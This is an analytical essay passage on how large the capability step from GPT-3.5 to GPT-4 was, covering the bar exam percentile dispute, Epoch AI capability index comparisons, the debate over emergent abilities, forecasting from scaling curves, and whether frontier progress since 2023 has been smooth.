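The most widely publicised result came from the Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing exam for lawyers in the United States. Half of its 400 points come from multiple-choice questions and half from essays. OpenAI reported a score of 213 for GPT-3.5 and 298 for GPT-4, placing them at around the 10th and 90th percentiles of test-takers. This was the largest percentile gain of any exam in the table. On the LSAT, the admission test for law schools, GPT-3.5 scored at about the 40th percentile and GPT-4 at about the 88th.

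Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to find the source of the 90th percentile OpenAI reported for GPT-4. The organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, and OpenAI cited no source. GPT-4's score of 298 is close to the 90th percentile on a chart of February results from Illinois, but most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. In February 2021, Illinois had 426 repeat takers and 284 first-time takers. On the corresponding chart for July, 298 is at about the 68th percentile.

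Martínez also estimated how GPT-4 compares with people taking the exam for the first time. He assumed their scores follow a bell curve and worked out its average and spread from official averages and pass rates. He then removed scores below 270, the most common pass mark, to compare GPT-4 with qualified lawyers.

| Comparison group | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Step in percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's estimate | about 10th | about 90th | 80 |
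| July test-takers | 1st | 68th | 67 |
| First-time test-takers | 2nd | 62nd | 60 |
| People who passed | 0th | 45th | 45 |

The abstract of his paper puts GPT-4 at the 48th percentile of people who passed. But in his detailed results, the 48th percentile corresponds to a score of 300, and GPT-4's score of 298 is at the 45th.

The correction lowers GPT-4's rank but doesn't change the 85-point gap between the two models' exam scores. Martínez's figures imply a standard deviation of about 35 points among first-time takers, so GPT-4 was ahead by about 2.4 standard deviations. Percentiles distort these differences much as the S-shaped curves in the previous section do. Ten more exam points move a first-time taker up by 11 percentiles near the average, but by only about 2 near GPT-3.5's score. OpenAI's 10th percentile for GPT-3.5 also seems too high. Martínez puts that model at about the 2nd percentile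 on the February chart, so the step would have been about 88 percentiles if OpenAI had used that chart for both models.

When Martínez repeated the multiple-choice half of the exam to check GPT-4's reported score of 298, GPT-4 got 75.6% right, almost exactly the original 75.7%. *Putting GPT-4o to the Sword* (2024) gives 45.1% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4's result also depended on the prompt. It got 70.9% right when Martínez simply asked it to answer each question, and 79.5% when he added worked examples and detailed instructions. That 8.6-point difference is more than a quarter of the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and it moves GPT-4 from the 70th to the 95th percentile of July test-takers on this half of the exam.

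The score on the essay half is less reliable. The graders were lawyers on the research team who, as far as Martínez could establish, had no training in marking bar exams. They compared GPT-4's essays with examples of good answers instead of using the official marking guide, and they didn't mark blind at first. These problems don't show whether the essay score was too high or too low.

VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who ran the original test reject Martínez's conclusion. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* reports that two of them, Daniel Martin Katz and Michael James Bommarito, had found a total score of 297, but the one-point difference doesn't matter here. The dispute is about the comparison group, and Martínez has the better case, because a group made up mostly of people who have failed before poorly represents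 everyone who takes the exam. He still calls the gain over GPT-3.5 "clearly an impressive leap".

Even in research on the bar exam, "GPT-3.5" could mean more than one model. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) tested text-davinci-003, a version for developers, a few months before GPT-4 came out. The right answer was among that model's top two choices 71% of the time, and the researchers predicted that a language model would soon pass the multiple-choice half of the exam. Katz and his colleagues later used ChatGPT when they compared GPT-3.5's percentiles with GPT-4's.

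### Six pairs of snapshots

Epoch AI's September 2026 table lists scores for two snapshots of the original GPT-4 and three of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a later member of the GPT-3.5 series. The step in ECI points is different for each of the six GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 pairs.

| | GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 (112.95) | GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 (118.21) | GPT-3.5 Turbo, January 2024 (114.33) |
|---|---|---|---|
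| GPT-4, March 2023 (126.19) | 13.2 | 8.0 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 (121.92) | 9.0 | 3.7 | 7.6 |

The 13.2 figure is the closest in this table to the step at GPT-4's launch, because it compares the earliest listed snapshot of each model. The match is inexact because the June snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo came out three months after GPT-4. The 9.0 figure is more relevant to a developer who was choosing between the two models in the summer of 2023, because OpenAI released both of those snapshots on 13 June.

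The 3.7-point gap is useful for the narrower purpose of comparing the newest GPT-3.5 of November 2023 with a GPT-4 snapshot that a cautious developer might have kept using since June. It is misleading as a measure of the step between generations, because GPT-3.5 Turbo gained 5.3 points after GPT-4 was already on sale, and this GPT-4 snapshot scores 4.3 points below the original.

Those changes between versions with the same name may not be real, because all these scores are imprecise. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score even falls by 3.9 points between November and January. The 90% interval is 120.78 to 130.06 for the March GPT-4 and 105.08 to 117.63 for the June GPT-3.5 Turbo. These don't overlap, so GPT-4 was very probably better. For the pair with a gap of 3.7 points, the intervals are 115.98 to 124.24 and 108.79 to 121.21, which overlap a lot. If the errors in the two models' scores are independent,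 the 90% interval is roughly 6 to 22 points for the 13.2-point step and roughly −3 to 13 points for the 3.7-point step. A step of 9 points would be compatible with both.

In an earlier edition of Epoch AI's index, which covers models up to December 2025, the estimated step is 7.2 points, from 118.62 for GPT-3.5 to 125.80 for GPT-4. That edition has a single entry for GPT-3.5, dated March 2022.

There are also two cruder ways to estimate the step. The first uses WinoGrande, the common-sense test that Ho and colleagues gave a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. OpenAI reported scores of 81.6% for GPT-3.5 and 87.5% for GPT-4, which puts the models 0.46 units apart on that scale, or about 10 ECI points. The second uses METR's time horizons. In Epoch's data, the horizon is 36 seconds for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct and 5.4 minutes for GPT-4, a ninefold increase, or 3.2 doublings. At a little over 4 ECI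 points per doubling, that is 13 or 14 points. A single test is a weak basis for a conversion, and each calculation may use yet another version of GPT-3.5. Still, both results are in the upper half of the table, and about 10 points, give or take several, seems a fair estimate of the step at launch.

### How long it took and how much compute

Whether 10 points was a jump also depends on how long it took, and that depends on which release counts as the start of GPT-3.5. OpenAI released the first models in the series in March 2022, ChatGPT in November 2022, and GPT-3.5 Turbo in March 2023. GPT-4 came twelve months after the first models, three and a half months after ChatGPT, and two weeks after GPT-3.5 Turbo.

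In Epoch's earlier edition, the frontier rose by about 8.3 points a year before April 2024. The table below shows the first section's test for a discontinuity, using that rate.

| | GPT-3.5 dated March 2022 | GPT-3.5 dated November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Step of 7.2 points | 2 months behind the trend | 7 months ahead |
| Step of 13.2 points | 7 months ahead | 16 months ahead |

Only the top-left result takes its score and date from the same entry in one edition, and by that measure GPT-4 was not a jump. Epoch has no separate score for the model behind ChatGPT at its launch, so the other three results rely on the assumption that a GPT-3.5 model from 2022 was as good as one tested under another date.

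Epoch fitted the rate behind the top-left result to data that include GPT-4, which pulls the result towards the trend. The GPT-3.5 entry also doesn't identify the snapshots used for its score. If some of the results came from later and better versions, 118.62 is too high for March 2022 and the real step was larger. A user who went from ChatGPT to GPT-4 in a few months probably saw more progress than usual for that time, but the evidence isn't enough to tell whether it was half a year's worth or more than a year's.

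Some of the rise may have come before GPT-4. InstructGPT, which OpenAI released in January 2022, scores 104.57 in the same edition, 14 points below the GPT-3.5 model released seven weeks later. That would be a larger step than the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and it came before ChatGPT introduced most people to these models. The size of this step is uncertain, because Epoch warns against relying on exact scores from before 2023 and InstructGPT's interval runs from 80 to 112.

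There is even less evidence about compute. OpenAI kept GPT-4's training compute secret, although it said it had predicted some of GPT-4's results from much smaller models. Epoch estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, with a 90% interval from 0.8 to 4.4 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Its data have no figure for GPT-3.5. The nearest earlier model whose compute can be estimated from published information is GPT-3, from 2020, at 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup>. GPT-4 therefore used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, or between 26 and 140 times across Epoch's interval for GPT-4. Outsiders don't know how much of that increase had already gone into GPT-3.5, so they can't calculate how many points GPT-4 gained over GPT-3.5 for each tenfold increase in compute.

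### Why GPT-5 felt like a smaller step

GPT-5 scores 23.8 ECI points above GPT-4, nearly twice the largest estimate for the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Epoch fixes GPT-5's score at 150, so all the uncertainty in this difference comes from GPT-4's score, whose interval implies a step of 20 to 29 points. Time horizons also grew more from GPT-4 to GPT-5 (about 25 times) than from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 (9 times).

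The benchmarks that made GPT-4 famous left too little room for GPT-5 to show an equally large gain. On MMLU, for example, GPT-4 gained 16.4 points over GPT-3.5 and reached 86.4%, so GPT-5 could have gained at most 13.6. Epoch AI therefore compared the generations on tests that were prominent in each period and on which the older model had scored poorly. This selection avoids the ceiling, but it also favours large gains.

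The larger step took 29 months, though, and OpenAI's customers got most of it before GPT-5 came out.

| OpenAI release | Date | ECI | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 1.2 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 7.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 6.0 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 4.4 |
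| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 2.9 |

The two largest gains came with o1-mini and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning models, which didn't have "GPT" in their names. GPT-5 added only an eighth of the total gain.

If this explains the disappointment, we would expect critics of GPT-5 to have compared it with recent models, as Wildeford did. As well as comparing it with Gemini and Grok 4, he noted that it came first on Deep Research Bench, his favourite test of research and analysis, but by less than the margin of error. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), published on launch day, also listed the models that OpenAI had released since GPT-4, and described a slowdown across the industry "from giant leaps to incremental gains". The ECI doesn't support that claim. Scores rose by 9.9 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5, faster than the 8.3 a year that Epoch measured for the period before April 2024. Each release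 looked smaller because developers had divided the progress among more of them.

The name GPT-5 had also raised expectations. Each earlier whole-numbered GPT had used around 100 times as much training compute as the one before, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5's initial training on text would have needed about 10<sup>27</sup> operations to continue that pattern. Epoch estimates 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> for GPT-5, only about three times its figure for GPT-4 and probably less than GPT-4.5 used.

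OpenAI could do this because it had found a way to improve models with less compute. Developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for initial training as for post-training, the later stage that teaches a model how to respond. The methods behind reasoning models made post-training far more productive. Epoch roughly estimates that these methods could match an older model's performance with a tenth of the initial training compute. A large gain in capability therefore no longer required a much larger model. People who expected the usual hundredfold increase in training compute were disappointed by the smaller increase, but the ECI doesn't measure compute.

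Epoch also thinks that GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt to build GPT-5. It scores 137.63, so if OpenAI had released it as GPT-5, the step from GPT-4 would have been 11.4 points, less than half the actual step. GPT-4.5 also scored below o1, which OpenAI had released two months earlier.

Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* explains GPT-4's reputation differently, arguing that GPT-3.5 was useful as a proof of concept and little else, whereas companies such as Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley could build GPT-4 into products. Making a barely useful model useful can matter more to people than a larger improvement to a model that is already useful. This explanation fits the enthusiasm of 2023, but it is hard to test because no benchmark shows when a model becomes worth using.

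Some of the disappointment came from how OpenAI launched GPT-5. OpenAI made it the only option in ChatGPT without warning, and the router that chose between its fast and reasoning models failed at launch, according to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*. OpenAI soon gave paying users their older models back. The faulty router could explain complaints from people who had never used o1 or o3, but not Wildeford's verdict, which relied on benchmark results, some of them from Epoch's independent tests. GPT-5 scored 20.6 points above the last GPT-4o snapshot on the index, but Epoch's score is for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort. People who switched from GPT-4o and had their questions routed to the fast model got much less of that improvement.

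## Why steady improvement can look sudden on a single test

GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5 were large on some exams and absent on others. Some of this unevenness reflects real differences between skills, but it can also come from how a test turns ability into a score. A model family that improves at a constant rate can score near zero on a test for several generations and then solve most of it in the next.

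### Ten steps in a row

Suppose a task takes ten steps, and a single wrong step ruins the result. If a model gets each step right with probability p, regardless of how the other steps went, it completes the task with probability p<sup>10</sup>. Raising p from 0.80 to 0.95 increases the success rate from 11% to 60%, while the average number of correct steps rises only from 8 to 9.5.

Many benchmarks work this way. A program with one bad line usually fails its tests, and a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, describe the effect using a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. The loss on a token is low when the model gave that token a high probability. If the loss on each token of the correct answer is ℓ, the model gives each one a probability of e<sup>−ℓ</sup>, and its chance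 of getting all L tokens right is roughly

$$\text{accuracy}\approx\left(e^{-\ell}\right)^{L}=e^{-L\ell}.$$

Loss tends to fall smoothly as developers scale models up. In this made-up example, it halves each time the model becomes ten times larger.

| Relative size | Loss per token | Accuracy on one-token answers | Accuracy on ten-token answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 71% | 3% |
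| 100 | 0.17 | 84% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 92% | 42% |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 96% | 65% |

Scores on one-token answers rise most at first and then more slowly, while scores on ten-token answers barely improve at first and rise most between sizes 100 and 1,000.

A small test makes the late rise look even sharper. On a test of 100 ten-token questions, the smallest model in the table would score zero about nine times out of ten, so it would seem to lack the ability altogether. Gaps between model sizes have a similar effect, because someone who tested only the smallest and largest models would see a jump from 0% to 65%.

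Real errors aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. A model that misunderstands a task may get every step wrong, and one that checks its work may recover from a mistake. The formula therefore predicts exact scores poorly, but it explains the shape of many published curves.

### Tests that are too hard or too easy

A score can rise suddenly even when the tasks don't have many steps. On the S-curve behind the ECI, the same gain in capability can take a score from 1% to 5% on a test that is far too hard for the model, from 27% to 73% on one that matches its level, or from 95% to 99% on one that is far too easy.

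*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that combining easy and hard questions in one score can also create an apparent threshold, even if progress on each group is smoother.

On multiple-choice tests, a model usually gets a point only if it gives the correct option the highest probability. A model that gives the correct option 30% gets the point if the three wrong options have about 23% each, but not if one of them has 40%. Predicting the score therefore requires predicting how the model will divide its probability among the wrong options. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies this as the reason multiple-choice scores are so hard to forecast.

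### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have disagreed about whether such jumps come only from scoring. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". The paper plots published results from several model families against training compute. On a set of short arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models' scores stayed close to zero until about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, then rose sharply. On MMLU, models trained with about 10<sup>22</sup> operations did no better than guessing, while some trained with 3 to 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> did much better.

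Test scores that stay flat as models grow are easy to misread. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one worked example, and its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be to blame. PaLM, a later Google model trained with about eight times as much compute, beat chance without the changes they had proposed.

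These thresholds vary between models, though. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, PaLM beat chance with 62 billion weights, while GPT-3 had not with 175 billion. Wei and colleagues suggested that better training data and differences in design might explain this.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" also considers whether all-or-nothing scoring makes steady improvement look sudden. It reports that on six BIG-Bench tasks, loss on the correct answers improved even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. But it calls the scoring explanation incomplete at best, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer.

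#### The case for a mirage

A year later, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps came from the researcher's choice of metric. They had four sizes of GPT-3 multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they scored the answers as right or wrong, the ability seemed to appear suddenly for answers of four or five digits. They then rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens to add, delete or replace to correct an answer. On that measure, performance improved smoothly with model size.

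However, edit distance is an odd measure of arithmetic. The sum of 1,234 and 5,678 is 6,912. If each digit is a token, the answers 6,913 and 1,912 get the same score because each has one wrong digit, even though the first is off by 1 and the second by 5,000. Schaeffer and colleagues' other check on the same tasks is more convincing because it keeps the original right-or-wrong scoring. They generated more questions and found that even the smallest models beat chance and that accuracy rose smoothly with size.

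"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined a list of claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench. More than 92% appeared under two metrics, one requiring an exact match with the answer and the other giving a point only when the correct option had the highest probability. This would be weaker evidence that the metrics cause the jumps if most BIG-Bench results used those two metrics anyway. But the researchers also rescored LaMDA, a Google model family, on tasks where it had shown jumps. The jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to each option.

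In their last experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues created jumps on purpose. Image models improved smoothly at classifying handwritten characters, but the improvement looked sudden when they gave credit only for classifying every character in a set correctly. This shows that a metric can create an apparent jump, but it doesn't show that metrics create every jump. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may still have emergent abilities.

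#### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) gave the most direct reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion weights, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and plotted their scores on 12 benchmarks against training loss instead of size. Models with the same loss got nearly the same scores, however large they were.

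Scores improved from the start on eight of the benchmarks, but on the other four they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. These four were MMLU, C-Eval (a similar exam in Chinese), the grade-school mathematics test GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. Du and colleagues suspect that difficulty explains the split, because scores on a reading test with much the same question format as MMLU improved from the start.

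They repeated the analysis of MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score (lower is better), and the threshold remained. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but only to about what a model would get by giving every option the same probability. On a four-option question, that score is 0.75, while a model that puts all its confidence in a random option averages 1.5. A model can therefore halve its Brier score by becoming less confident, without learning anything about the subject. This could explain some of the smooth progress that Schaeffer and colleagues found with this metric.

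A threshold in loss also implies a threshold in size. If loss L falls with the number of weights N according to

$$L(N)=L_\infty+\left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where L<sub>∞</sub>, N<sub>0</sub> and α are constants, then it reaches a threshold η (eta) at

$$N=N_0\,(\eta-L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}.$$

Smaller models score at chance and larger ones don't, although loss changes smoothly throughout.

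This is good evidence that metrics can't explain every flat start. But Du and colleagues found that scores rose gradually, rather than jumping, once the loss fell below 2.2. They didn't try continuous metrics on the two mathematics tests, where the need to get several steps right could explain the flat start. Other developers also can't look for the same threshold in their own models, because the loss depends on the training text and on how a model divides it into tokens.

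Other work gives reasons to expect some abrupt changes. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval problem that a transformer, the usual design for a language model, can't solve unless it has enough layers. Changing the metric can't remove that limit, but the result doesn't show that having too few layers caused the jumps on ordinary benchmarks. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, including word length and vocabulary. This makes a scoring artefact less likely, though the models were small.

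Overall loss can fall smoothly even if individual skills improve suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a hypothesis by Michaud and others that models learn many separate small skills, and that some tasks require a combination of them. Overall loss averages over all of these skills. If the answers to arithmetic problems made up one token in 100,000, a sudden fall in their loss from 2.3 to 0.1 would lower the average by only 0.00002. This averaging can't fully explain the results on the six BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues checked, because they measured loss on those tasks' own answers and found that it improved before the scores rose.

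The metric argument therefore probably explains a large share of the early examples, but Du and colleagues' results on MMLU and C-Eval remain exceptions. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, raises the question of whether an ability still counts as emergent if it jumps on a right-or-wrong metric but improves continuously on a finer one. The finer metric is more useful for forecasting because it may show progress before the jump. But the rise from 11% to 60% does matter to someone who needs all ten steps done correctly.

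### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

If loss changes smoothly, a developer should be able to predict it before training a large model. OpenAI tried this with GPT-4. Shortly after training began, the company predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. It fitted the curve

$$L(C)=aC^{b}+c$$

to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. C is the compute, and c is the loss that would remain however much compute one used. OpenAI's published chart shows GPT-4 landing very close to the predicted value.

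The company also predicted results on part of HumanEval, the test of short Python programs, from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. It used the formula

$$-\text{average of }\log(\text{pass rate})=\alpha C^{-k},$$

where α and k are positive constants. The logarithm undoes the effect of requiring many correct steps. In the table of model sizes above, accuracy on ten-token answers climbs unevenly from 0.1% to 65%, but minus its logarithm halves from row to row, from 6.9 to 3.5, 1.7, 0.9 and 0.4. An extrapolation that would fail on the percentages works on the logarithms.

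OpenAI recorded its predictions of GPT-4's HumanEval performance before the model finished training. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for most of the others. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

The method works only on problems that every model in the comparison solves at least some of the time, because the logarithm of a zero pass rate is undefined. OpenAI could therefore use it to predict how much GPT-4 would improve on problems that small models occasionally solved, but not to predict which problems GPT-4 would be the first to solve. Those problems matter most in a debate about sudden new abilities.

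Trends can even reverse. The Hindsight Neglect task tests whether a model can judge a bet by what the person knew beforehand, regardless of how it turned out. It is one of several tasks on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones. GPT-4's accuracy rose, though extending the downward trend would have suggested an even lower score. OpenAI listed this as an example of a capability that was still hard to predict.

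So the GPT-4 results support forecasting loss over a very large range of compute, and some task scores over a smaller range. We can't use them to predict which task a new model will suddenly become able to do.

Later research has made some progress on that problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method by Snell and colleagues that trains small models further on a target task, which makes the ability appear in less capable models than it otherwise would. Researchers can then measure how this shift depends on the amount of extra training and estimate when the ability will appear without it. The method has predicted whether an ability would emerge in models with up to four times as much compute, which is far less than the increase of about 70 times from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

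Signals inside a model may also give some warning, because the internal mechanisms for a skill sometimes form before the skill affects the model's answers. However, Barez and colleagues found that nearly all such evidence is retrospective, because researchers looked for an ability's precursors already knowing when it had appeared. Repeated training runs with different random starting points usually gain abilities at similar stages, but some differ substantially. A forecast from a single small run could therefore fail even if the method is sound.

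### From under 10% to 88% on FrontierMath

FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch's mathematics benchmark, is a recent example. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10%, while Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on a corrected version of the test. The two models are 12.5 points apart on the ECI, about half the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. That is a large step, but the difference in Tier 4 scores makes it look much larger.

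The problems changed between the two scores, so 78 points isn't an exact measure of the gain. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and released the corrected set in June 2026, with 43 Tier 4 problems instead of the original 50. Opus 4.5 may have lost points for correct answers. If the answer key had been wrong for 42% of the Tier 4 problems, and Opus 4.5 had solved those as often as the rest, a correct key would have raised its score from at most 10% to at most 17%. This estimate is rough because errors may have been more or less common in Tier 4, and the removed problems may have been unusually hard. But it suggests the corrections explain only a small part of the rise.

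The S-curve can explain most of the jump. Suppose Opus 4.5 would have scored 10% on the corrected set. A curve through that score and Fable 5's 88% predicts about 67% for GPT-5.5, whose ECI score lies between theirs. GPT-5.5 scored about 75%, which is three or four more problems than predicted. The scores are therefore compatible with a smooth but steep rise, although they aren't an independent test of it, because the ECI uses FrontierMath results among many others.

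Predicting this rise from Opus 4.5's score would have been much harder. Ho and colleagues note that forecasting is especially difficult before models reach the steep part of the curve. Scores that low give little information about a test's slope. If the slope had been half as steep, the same gain of 12.5 ECI points would have raised the score from 10% to only 47%.

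## Whether the frontier has moved smoothly since 2023

FrontierMath's hardest problems went from mostly unsolved to mostly solved between two models, but that was one test. The ECI combines dozens of tests, and models reach the steep part of each test's S-curve at different times, so the index should show fewer sudden rises. Since September 2024 the ECI frontier has followed an almost straight line, gaining about 14 points a year. Progress was less regular in the eighteen months before that. The frontier barely moved for a year after GPT-4, and it is still unclear whether it then jumped or only sped up.

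### Measuring a jump in years

The first section's test for a jump converts extra progress into time:

$$\text{discontinuity in years}=\frac{\text{observed score}-\text{predicted score}}{\text{earlier yearly rate}}.$$

The measure comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studied whether technologies tend to improve in leaps. It examined 37 historical trends, including the size of ships and the power of explosives, and reported in 2020 that ten events, including the first nuclear weapons, had each added more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. Such large jumps are probably rarer than those numbers suggest, because AI Impacts looked for trends in which people already suspected a jump. Many of the trends also ran for decades or centuries, so the chance of a jump in any one year was small.

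A century is also too long a yardstick for AI. Ten years of progress at 6 points a year would be 60 ECI points, more than the 41 points between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. A jump worth one year of progress could still matter a great deal to people who have to prepare for the next model, so it makes sense to look for models that were many months ahead of the trend.

### o1-mini and GPT-6 Astra

The best candidate is o1-mini, the first reasoning model to set a record. Epoch AI estimates that the best non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and that the best reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year since o1-mini. Claude 3.5 Sonnet set the previous record of 130 in June 2024. Twelve weeks (0.23 years) later, o1-mini scored 136.64, a gain of 6.64 points. At 6 points a year, that gives

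$$\frac{6.64-6\times 0.23}{6}\approx 0.9\text{ years}.$$

The 90% interval for o1-mini runs from 132.97 to 138.02, which gives a range of 0.3 to 1.1 years for the jump. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score is fixed, so it adds no uncertainty.

The choice of earlier rate matters even more, because defensible rates give very different answers. Epoch's 6 points a year isn't strictly an earlier rate, since five of the ten models used to estimate it came out after o1-mini.

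| Earlier rate (points a year) | Where the rate comes from | Size of the o1-mini jump |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | the gain from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.0 years |
| 6 | Epoch's line for non-reasoning models | 0.9 years |
| 8.3 | Epoch's estimate for the frontier before April 2024 | 0.6 years |
| 15.5 | Epoch's estimate for the frontier after April 2024 | 0.2 years |

o1-mini was either about ten weeks or two years ahead of the trend, depending on how fast one thinks the frontier was already moving in the summer of 2024.

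GPT-6 Astra is the other obvious candidate, because its release in September 2026 brought a lot of talk of a leap. A later Epoch page puts it at 167. Claude Fable 5 had scored 162.48 in June, 0.235 years earlier, so at 14 points a year the result is

$$\frac{4.52-14\times 0.235}{14}\approx 0.09\text{ years},$$

or about one month. Claude Fable 5's own interval runs from 159.33 to 165.76. Across that range, Astra goes from two months behind the trend to almost four months ahead, before any allowance for error in Astra's score or for the difference between the two editions of the index. One month is well within the measurement error.

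Both calculations start from a single record-holder, so an unusually good or bad predecessor distorts them. A line through many models is a steadier baseline. On the day o1-mini came out, it was 4 points above Epoch's line for non-reasoning models, which was at about 132.6. That put it about eight months ahead of the trend. Epoch also calculated a 90% band for the next model on that line, by refitting the trend to 500 resampled versions of the index and adding the usual scatter around it. The band ran from about 127.3 to 137.7, so even o1-mini was within it, though close to the top. Astra was 1.7 points above the line for reasoning models, or about six weeks ahead, and near the middle of a band from 162.0 to 170.8.

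The thirteen reasoning models that set records up to June 2026 stayed close to their trend line. The furthest above it was o1, by 1.7 points, and the furthest below was GPT-5 Pro, by 2.2. The line rises 14 points a year, so neither was more than about two months ahead of or behind it. Part of this regularity comes from fitting the line to these same models and including only those that beat every earlier one, which leaves out disappointing releases. A record could still have landed 6 or 8 points above the line, but none did.

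### The year that GPT-4 led

The non-reasoning models followed their line less closely. GPT-4 was about 3 points above it in March 2023. The next record-holder, Claude 3 Opus, was almost 3 points below it in February 2024 and had improved on GPT-4 by only 0.3 points. Non-reasoning models gained 11.4 points between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, an average of 6 points a year, but 11.1 of those points came in the last twelve months of that period.

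GPT-4 therefore stayed at the top unusually long. In a July 2026 analysis, Epoch AI counted how many days each record-holder led the index.

| Model | Reached the top | Days at the top |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 352 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 98 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 84 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 61 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 58 |

Since GPT-4, 17 models have led, for a median of about seven weeks each. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* takes this as a sign of both how far ahead GPT-4 was and how much competition has grown since. The scores support the first reading, since no other developer's model from 2023 came within 5 points of GPT-4 in Epoch's September table. Rivals needed most of a year to catch up, and OpenAI released nothing clearly better in the meantime.

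Short leads are weaker evidence about whether progress is smooth. At 14 points a year, the frontier gains about 1.9 points in seven weeks, which is less than the uncertainty on most of the scores. Epoch counts any increase as a change of leader, however small, and notes that several leads would be moderately longer if it required a statistically significant difference. The order can also change when Epoch refits the index. In the July edition, GPT-5.5 Pro still led Claude Fable 5 by 161.29 to 161.00, but by September Claude Fable 5 was ahead. Leads will also be short if three developers each release a model every few months, even when every model is exactly on trend.

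### One bent line or two separate ones

Everyone who has fitted a line to these scores finds that the frontier moved faster in 2025 than in 2023, but the shape of the speedup depends on the kind of line they used.

Epoch AI first fitted a line with one bend, extending the index back to December 2021 to do so. Using the 17 models that had set records by December 2025, the researchers tried 5,000 possible dates for the bend and fitted two straight segments that met at each date. The best-fitting date was 8 April 2024, with gains of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after. This is the 90% acceleration mentioned in the first section, or 85% before rounding up.

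The bent line scored better than a single straight one on two standard measures that penalise extra complexity, by 13.5 to 1 and 5.7 to 1. When the researchers resampled the data 2,000 times, it scored better about 90% of the time on one measure and 80% on the other. This is decent evidence of a speed-up, but its size and timing are uncertain. The 90% intervals put the later rate at 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier one, and the date of the bend between March 2023 and August 2024.

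Epoch's analysis from September 2026 instead fits separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. The lines don't have to meet, so this version allows a jump. When o1-mini came out, the line for reasoning models was already 4.7 points above the line for non-reasoning models, a gap equal to about nine months of non-reasoning progress.

| Description | Rate before | Rate after | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
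| One bent line | 8.3 points a year | 15.5 points a year | none possible |
| Two separate lines | 6 points a year | 14 points a year | 4.7 points in September 2024 |

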